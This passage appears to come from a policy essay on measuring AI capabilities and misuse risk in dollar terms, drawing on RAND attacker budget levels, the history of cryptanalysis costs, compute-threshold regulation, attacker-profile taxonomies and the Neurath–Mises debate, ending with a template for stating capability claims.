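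### Attackers' budgets

Security analysts use dollar thresholds to describe who might carry out an attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defined five levels of "operational capacity" for groups that might try to steal a model:

| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
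| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

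The levels also differ in the infrastructure and access that attackers start with, so the budget is only one part of each definition.

A later RAND report applies these levels to protecting the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to secure than a model's weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns one of the levels to each of its attack scenarios. For example, an amateur with $1,000 runs social-engineering scams, and a syndicate with $1 million floods a service with traffic to knock it offline.

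If an attack costs $1 million and compute is the only expense, a 13-fold yearly fall in prices brings it within a level 2 attacker's $10,000 budget after 1.8 years and an amateur's budget after 2.7 years. If prices fall 5-fold a year, it takes 2.9 and 4.3 years. Amateurs far outnumber syndicates, so any estimate of how often the attack will happen has to account for the growing number of people who can afford it.

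Few attacks require only compute, though. Ten professionals working for four months put in about 6,400 hours. At $85 an hour, the average rate Mercor paid its experts, they would cost $544,000, over half of a syndicate's budget if that budget has to cover their pay. Cheaper tokens would bring that operation within reach of a level 2 attacker only if the model could do most of the professionals' work.

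An amateur who can afford 1,000 hours of computing on one machine still can't finish within a time limit of several days unless the work can run on many machines at once. Independent attempts can run in parallel, but an agent that needs each result before taking its next step may reach the limit before spending its budget.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs affect both kinds of threshold. In the paper's model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which produce an AI system with performance f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware progress raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so each dollar buys more performance every year.

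Falling prices have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers can also reach higher performance than before.

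Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual whose budgets never change. The large developer reaches a dangerous capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer has capabilities that neither of the others can afford.

A fixed $100 million threshold on training is therefore a reasonable way to find the developers most likely to encounter a new danger first, but a poor way to find everyone who can reproduce it later. The best model that someone can train for $99 million also improves each year because of the performance effect, and it remains exempt.

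Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should use the time between a capability's first discovery and its spread to prepare defenses. The crossing-time formula roughly estimates this period. If a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, a malicious group with $1 million could afford to match it after about 4.8 years.

The estimate of 4.8 years is too long for many cases, because the group may not have to train a model. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that people can also get a capability through an API, by downloading released weights, or by stealing them. An API provider can at least monitor its users and cut them off, but a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If someone releases the model's weights after six months, the wait falls from 4.8 years to six months plus any time the group needs before it can afford to run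 the model.

The model's other assumptions are less favorable to small groups. Large developers have increased their spending much faster than others, and they often keep their best algorithms secret, so their lead can grow. The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it has for recognizing handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Extra money then buys the leader almost no improvement, and everyone else catches up. At that point, the outcome depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense.

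### The price of breaking codes

Cryptographers have been putting prices on attacks for about 50 years, which gives us some idea of how well such forecasts hold up.

In 1977 the US government adopted DES, a cipher with 2^56 possible keys. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, at a cost of roughly $5,000 per key. They expected falling hardware costs to reduce this to around $50 within ten years. The government's standards agency thought the machine would be harder and more expensive to build than they estimated. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine with about 57,000 custom chips that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

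The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the first publicly known machine in 1998 for under $250,000 and used it to win a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. A typical search would have taken about four and a half days.

The machine cost an eightieth of Diffie and Hellman's estimate but was about nine times slower. Matching their half-day average would have taken nine such machines, or about $2.25 million, so the price of the same speed had fallen only ninefold in 21 years. Matching Wiener's 3.5 hours would have taken over 30 machines and nearly $8 million. Part of the difference is that the earlier figures were paper estimates for large factory orders, while this was a small group's first working machine. The early estimates put the cost of breaking DES lower than anyone had publicly demonstrated, but they were right that a fairly modest organisation would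 be able to do it.

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and they can let someone pass off a forged document as genuine. Finding one was supposed to take about 2^80 steps. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer.

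In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel, based on a later and faster method. It put the cost of a collision at $2.77 million that year, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. The forecast cost falls about 1.6-fold a year, which is slow compared with the fall in AI prices.

By 2015, researchers who had moved much of the work to graphics chips estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, far below Walker's forecast. Their estimate helped persuade the industry group that sets rules for web certificates to drop a plan to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates longer. But when Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, the main part of the computation would have cost $110,000 at the cheapest cloud rates and $560,000 at standard ones. Walker's forecast implies about $280,000 for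 that year, between those two figures.

Walker's forecast was less accurate once the method improved again. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin paid about $75,000 for a more difficult kind of collision. They estimated that an ordinary one would cost $11,000, compared with about $69,000 on Walker's trend. Leurent and Peyrin's improvements had reduced the work for an ordinary collision by a factor of about 11, which more than accounts for the difference.

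The most recent case is HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

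This $100,000 paid for finding a method, whereas the DES and SHA-1 prices are for running one. Once the method is published, others get it for free. Running the attack on a full-strength key is a separate expense.

Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and breaking an n-bit key takes about 2^n steps. If a new method halves the strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits, the work falls by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. If computing became 13 times cheaper every year, the cost of breaking the original key would take about 17 years to fall by the same factor. If computing became 1.4 times cheaper every year, that would take about 130 years.

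New methods upset the forecasts for SHA-1 and HAWK but not for DES, which attackers broke by trying every key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers did it in eight months in 1994, using a method invented after his estimate. We can't calculate a failure rate from these examples, because people remember the ciphers that broke. AES, which replaced DES in 2001, has held up so far, since the best published general attack on the full cipher is only a few times faster than trying every key.

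A forecast based on falling prices is therefore most reliable when attackers can only do the same work more cheaply. This is seldom the case for AI capabilities, because people are always looking for better prompts, software and training methods. If AI also makes the search for new methods cheaper, as it did with HAWK, sudden drops in cost may become more common.

### Ways to update a threshold

The simplest remedy is to review the threshold on a schedule. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, keeping the error within a factor of k requires a review at least every ln(k) ÷ ln(r) years. For a factor of two, that means about every three months at a 13-fold yearly decline and every six months at the 4.2-fold rate used for training. With annual reviews, the error can reach a factor of r before it is corrected.

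Legislation is slower still. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's new AI office will start recommending updates in 2028. If each change takes a year to recommend and another to pass, a threshold on training costs could be off by a factor of almost 18.

A review also has to lead to a change. The US government reviewed DES every five years and renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. The 1993 renewal came months after Wiener published the $1 million design. The government withdrew the standard in 2005, seven years after the Electronic Frontier Foundation built its machine.

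A second option is to tie the threshold to a fixed-capability price, so that it falls automatically:

new threshold = original threshold × (capability's price now ÷ its original price)

This corrects the error from using consumer prices, but someone has to choose the index. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written for a fellowship at MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla calculated how fast the cost of running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks fell at various score levels. The median fall was 73-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 32,000-fold. Leaving out one score level, where the early and very expensive model o1 distorted the trend, reduced the weighted average to 27-fold. After a year, a $1 million threshold would fall to about $37,000 at the 27-fold rate, $14,000 at the 73-fold rate and $31 at the 32,000-fold rate.

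An index based on several benchmarks, with a limit on how far the threshold can move in a year, would avoid the worst of this, but it would still be hard to use in law. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A fixed number does better than an index on both criteria.

Indexing would also change who has to comply. After three years of 4.2-fold annual declines, a $100 million training threshold would fall to $1.3 million, and many small companies and research groups would exceed it. Because of this access effect, a regulator who wants to cover every model with a given capability has to cover more developers each year. Covering only the largest developers would let others reach the same capability without supervision.

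Indexing works better for attackers' budgets. An analyst can keep RAND's levels unchanged, since a criminal's $10,000 budget stays the same when prices fall, and recalculate the price of each attack whenever a cheaper model or a new method comes out.

Setting the threshold in operations removes the effect of chip prices, but not of better algorithms. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Under the earlier H100 assumptions, runs at these two limits would cost about $1.9 million and $19,000 at October's transaction price. Someone below the limit could also try to make up for a smaller model by spending more on test-time compute.

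Ruiloba Portilla tested how far this works by comparing models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000. That is only about 14 times as many, although the 25-fold exchange rate given earlier comes from these counts. At the 25-fold rate, making a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 one would take about 16,000 times as much test-time compute. Because performance eventually levelled off in every period the data covered, Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds remain useful but should leave room for the capability that test-time compute can add.

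That conclusion is weaker for misuse than for ordinary use. The analysis didn't cover repeated attempts, which an attacker can make whenever successes are easy to recognise. The training figures for most closed models were also outside estimates, which can be too high.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that developers could use test-time compute during training to get around the threshold. A model that reasons for a long time can produce better answers than it would give quickly, and a developer can train the next model on those answers. That model starts out more capable, so it can produce better training data for the one after it. Each training run could stay below the threshold while most of the compute goes into generating the data. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers are doing this, but the falling cost of running models makes it more affordable every year.

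## What a dollar total leaves out

Adding up the prices of a known list of inputs is easy, but it is harder to say whether someone with that much money could get everything on the list. They can if every input is for sale in any quantity, at a posted price, and within the time allowed. The conversion into dollars is then exact, because any two people with the same sum can buy the same things.

A dollar total describes some jobs almost completely, such as correcting 10,000 transcripts through an API. If each request costs 2 cents and doesn't depend on the others, the whole job costs $200, half of it costs $100, and a student pays the same as a bank. A dollar total describes the speech recognizer in the earlier ledger less well, because the dataset's owner sells only a whole license and the dialect speakers may be busy until next month. The $35,000 total is still right for a buyer who got everything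 on the list, but having $35,000 doesn't guarantee that a buyer can build the recognizer.

### Time

Extra machines save time only on work that can run in parallel. Suppose a job takes 200 hours on one machine, and 20 of those hours go to steps that each need the previous step's result. At $3 per machine-hour, the job costs $600 however many machines the buyer rents, provided they return the extra ones when only one can work. The job takes 38 hours with ten machines and just under 22 with a hundred, but it can't take less than 20 with any number of machines.

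Cryptographers have a unit that includes time, the "dollarday". In *Key Lengths*, Lenstra uses it to measure attacks by multiplying the price of the equipment by the days it runs. A 1980 estimate for breaking the DES cipher assumed a $50 million machine running for two days, or 100 million dollardays. Wiener's 1993 design needed about 150,000. One number is enough because a key search can be divided perfectly among processors, so a machine that costs half as much takes twice as long.

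Bernstein's *The notion of computation cost* describes a dispute over a similar unit, the dollar-second. The 1998 DES machine contained $130,000 of hardware and could search every key in about 800,000 seconds, which comes to 104 billion dollar-seconds. When Bernstein used this measure for attacks on another kind of cipher, a 2002 paper co-written by Lenstra called it new and non-standard. Bernstein replied that chip designers had long used it and that it led to the same conclusions, but he went back to publishing time and hardware cost separately.

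Stating money and time separately is safer, because doubling the money does not always halve the time, even for DES. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, write the 1998 machine as [130,000, 112 hours, 1998], giving the dollars, the average search time and the year. They report that, for such a small project, doubling the budget would have quadrupled the speed. A $260,000 machine would then have taken 28 hours, reducing the total from about 607,000 dollardays to 303,000.

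The definition of a capability's price already includes a deadline, which answers most of this objection. But it also means each deadline has its own price. Buyers in a hurry can also pay for faster chips, or run several attempts at once and keep the first that succeeds.

### Inputs that only work together

Some inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is useless without more of the other. Suppose an experiment always needs 100 GPU-hours at $3 an hour and five hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour:

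number of experiments = the smaller of (GPU-hours ÷ 100) and (specialist hours ÷ 5)

Each experiment costs $800, but what an $80,000 budget achieves depends on how the buyer divides it:

| Spent on chips | Spent on the specialist | Enough chips for | Enough specialist time for | Experiments completed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $30,000 | $50,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | 166 | 60 | 60 |
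| $10,000 | $70,000 | 33 | 140 | 33 |

If the buyer in the first row moved $20,000 from the specialist to chips, the extra chips would be no use and the buyer would complete 40 fewer experiments. If the specialist has only 200 free hours before the deadline, the buyer can complete only 40 experiments, spending $32,000 and leaving $48,000 that can't be put to use.

A dollar price is still meaningful when inputs are complements, since the cheapest mix costs $800 per experiment. But treating all dollars as interchangeable then leads to mistakes. For example, a group with $80,000 of chip credits and no cash can't run a single experiment.

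Few real projects have such rigid proportions. A specialist might design smaller experiments, or an AI model might take over part of the specialist's job. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity of zero means that buyers keep the same proportions whatever the prices.

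The evidence on how easily labor and compute can replace each other in AI research is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers' labor and research compute in general. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per unit of labor. A second version of the model, which assumes that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, gives an estimate of −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and compute would be near-perfect complements. The paper acknowledges that it treats all labor as equal in quality and that companies' growing training runs explain much of the variation in its data.

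### Skill, organization and secrecy

Turning money into skill takes time because much expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Examples include a sense for when a training run is about to fail and knowledge of how a particular team works.

Suppose a manager hires ten engineers at $120 an hour for a four-week project, and each needs three weeks to learn the existing system. The manager pays $192,000 for 400 useful hours, or $480 per useful hour. If the project had a three-week deadline, the manager would get no useful hours from new hires, no matter how many they recruited.

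A buyer can sometimes avoid the delay by hiring a team that already works together, though a criminal may struggle to find one. AI can also supply some of the missing knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a trial in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The trial is good evidence that AI can supply knowledge people can put into words, but weaker evidence that it can supply practical skill.

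A dollar total leaves out the buyer's need for secrecy. A company that wants to surprise its rivals can't openly advertise fifty jobs for chip designers. A criminal who uses an API leaves records with the provider. If each purchase has an independent 5% chance of exposing the buyer, someone who makes 20 purchases has a 64% chance of being exposed.

We can put some of this risk into the budget as an expected cost. A 5% chance of losing $100,000 adds $5,000. This works for fines and lost business, but some people wouldn't risk prison for any sum. The risk also depends on the route, since a developer can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

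### Differences between buyers

Some buyers get more for the same sum than others do. At $120 an hour, $12,000 pays for 100 hours of engineering, but at $40 an hour it pays for 300.

A change in the exchange rate can make the same project cheaper for one buyer and more expensive for another. Suppose a project needs $10,000 of chips, which suppliers price in dollars, and local labor worth 100,000 pesos when a dollar buys ten pesos. The total is $20,000, or 200,000 pesos. If the peso loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the labor costs $8,000 and the chips cost 125,000 pesos. The total falls to $18,000 for a buyer paying in dollars but rises to 225,000 pesos for a local team paying in pesos.

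Some buyers already have part of what they need. A researcher with free use of a university's chips could build the $35,000 recognizer for $25,000 in cash. If the university could have rented out those chips, an economist would still count the other $10,000 as a cost. But the cash figure matters more for judging who can afford the project.

The best remedy is to describe who is spending the money. Few developers do this in detail. Zhang found that some safety policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, while others don't describe the attacker at all. One exception is the AI company Magic, whose 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on compute.

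Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Expands what anyone can do with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution that retains knowledge when people leave |
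| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

Infrastructure covers what attackers already have, and financial capacity covers what they can still buy. Zhang also separates facilities that attackers control from those they only use, because an employer or university can withdraw access.

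The five financial tiers are minimal (under $1,000), low ($1,000 to $50,000), moderate ($50,000 to $1 million), high ($1 million to $10 million) and substantial (over $10 million). Zhang set the boundaries by looking for clusters in what past attackers spent, then checked them against current prices for things like computing. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in a study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell into the two lowest tiers. Records of very expensive operations are rare, so Zhang treats the top tier as preliminary.

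Two example profiles show why the other attributes matter. The first is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone for one to six months with access to a shared laboratory and less than $1,000. The second is a criminal group of five with $50,000 to $1 million that wants results within a week. Zhang considers their overall capability broadly similar, but measured by money alone, the group would score at least 50 times higher.

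The researcher and the group also need different things from an AI model. The researcher already knows the subject, so a model would help most with planning and logistics. The group has more money and more skill with AI but knows less about its targets, so a model would help it more by filling gaps in its knowledge. Zhang suggests testing the researcher's case with planning tasks and participants who know the field, and the group's case with knowledge tasks spread over several sessions.

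The taxonomy needs more testing before evaluators can rely on it. In both examples, Zhang's description of the attackers' skill with AI seems to fit the tier below the one assigned to them, so two evaluators might easily classify the same attacker differently. The tiers also allow 12,500 combinations (five options for each of five attributes and four for infrastructure). Evaluators can test only a few of these and should say which they chose.

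### The argument between Neurath and Mises

Economists argued a century ago about whether a single unit can guide decisions that involve very different resources. Otto Neurath, a philosopher and economist, had studied wartime economies in which governments planned production directly. He defended calculation in kind, which compares plans by their quantities of different goods and their effects on people's lives, without converting everything into one unit.

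The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* supplement on Neurath describes a battleship captain who must fight far from home. The captain considers the ship's course, engine power, guns, ammunition and food, but not their prices. No formula gives the number of torpedoes that can replace a cannon. In another example, planners must choose between conserving coal and sparing workers. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect water or solar power to replace coal and on how much they care about future generations. Neurath thought they should compare the plans as wholes.

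Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that no one can plan complex production rationally without money. Market prices reflect the valuations of everyone who trades, show producers whether others could make better use of the same materials, and let people compare all goods in one unit. Without prices, a farmer could still choose between hunting and grazing, but a planner choosing among thousands of machines, materials and methods could not tell which combination wasted the least.

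Mises set two conditions for calculating in money. People must trade the goods used in production as well as the goods they consume, and they must use the same money for both. He also accepted that calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable leaves out the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil. The people deciding whether to build it should consider that beauty separately.

The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, argues that Mises considered a common unit a necessary aid in a complex economy, but never thought it was enough for a rational choice. Greenwood also criticises Neurath for refusing to explore ways of making goods partly comparable without markets. Uebel (2018), in *Calculation in Kind and Substantive Rationality*, concedes that calculation in kind can't meet the sociologist Max Weber's standard of formal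 rationality in a complex industrial society, but considers it indispensable for other judgements. Neurath's later defence was also more modest, since calculating in kind doesn't require abolishing money.

Mises argued that choosing between production methods requires prices, and this holds for routes to an AI capability. You can't tell from a list of GPU-hours, tokens and working hours alone whether to fine-tune a model or hire a contractor. His first condition, that the inputs be traded, also explains why a restricted model has no price for a buyer who can't get access to it.

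Neurath's objection holds when the question is whether a particular buyer can carry out the plan. The captain can use prices to equip the ship in port, but at sea has to fight with what is on board. Similarly, an agent with plenty of cash but only two days left and no dialect speakers may have to work without them.

### What other units preserve

Each rival unit keeps some information that a dollar total loses:

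| Unit | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The amount of arithmetic, even when prices change | Memory, data, labor and the cost of each operation |
| Tokens | How much a particular model reads and writes | Differences between models and work done outside them |
| Human-hours | How much of people's time a task takes | Differences in skill and pay |
| Energy | A physical quantity that a meter can record | The efficiency of the chips and most other costs |
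| Dollars | The relative prices of everything on sale | The order of the work and anything not on sale |

Results counted in computing operations are easier to reproduce than results stated in dollars. Lenstra and Verheul compared ciphers mainly by the computing work needed to break them because comparing equipment costs depended on subjective choices that changed over time.

The method with the fewest operations isn't always the cheapest. Bernstein explains in *Cost versus operations* that a simple step in a tiny circuit can cost far less than looking something up in a large memory. Bernstein's circuits for factoring large numbers use substantially more operations than ordinary computers, but they are cheaper to build and finish sooner.

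Counting operations can also understate the cost of an attack. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* gives the example of Shanks' method for solving a mathematical problem that some ciphers rely on. When the problem becomes a million times larger, the number of processor steps grows roughly 1,000-fold, but the full cost grows roughly 10,000-fold.

Hours of work have a similar weakness. Mises objected to them as a general unit because an hour of one kind of work isn't equivalent to an hour of another. They are still useful for describing a task's length, as METR's time horizons do.

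Before the First World War, some Austrian reformers were drawn to energy as a measure when planning how to share out fuel and materials fairly. For AI, energy use can indicate roughly how much computing a site does, but it is a poor guide to what a buyer pays. Electricity for one chip costs around 12 cents an hour, compared with $2.74 to rent an H100.

An evaluator can report quantities as well as a dollar total. Readers need the quantities to reprice the work next year, and they can't recover them from the total alone. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a $5,000 API bill could cover 1.25 billion input tokens, 250 million output tokens or any mixture in between.

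### The form of a defensible claim

To be defensible, a capability claim stated in dollars must include the date, the prices, the quantities in their native units, the time limit, the assumed access, the success rate and the checking method. The quantities must include failed runs and any research the buyer would need to repeat.

For example, suppose each attempt to build the speech recognizer has a 60% chance of success and, as before, the first attempt costs $35,000 and a second costs $15,000.

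| Part of the claim | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Build a recognizer for one named dialect that gets no more than 15% of words wrong |
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Prices | $2.50 per H100-hour; $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens; $8,000 for the dataset; $60 an hour on average for labor |
| Quantities for the first attempt | 4,000 H100-hours; 750 million input and 100 million output tokens; one non-exclusive license; 200 hours of labor |
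| Extra quantities for a second attempt | 4,000 H100-hours; 750 million input and 100 million output tokens |
| Time limit | Eight weeks |
| Access assumed | Ordinary commercial accounts with no special discounts; an owner willing to license the dataset; dialect speakers who can start within a week |
| Success rate | 84% within two attempts |
| Checking method | A test on two hours of transcribed recordings that the buyer kept out of training |
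| Price | Up to $50,000; $41,000 on average |

The 84% comes from 1 − 0.4², which assumes the two attempts fail independently. The true rate would be lower if the same bad transcripts could make both fail.

An inability claim needs the same details, along with the routes that the evaluator tried and the limit on each attempt.

A reader with the full table can adapt the claim to a different buyer or date. If the rent for an H100 rises to $4 an hour, the two attempts cost up to $62,000. If the buyer already has the chips, the attempts cost up to $30,000 in cash. If the dialect speakers can't start for two months, the buyer will miss the eight-week deadline however much they spend.
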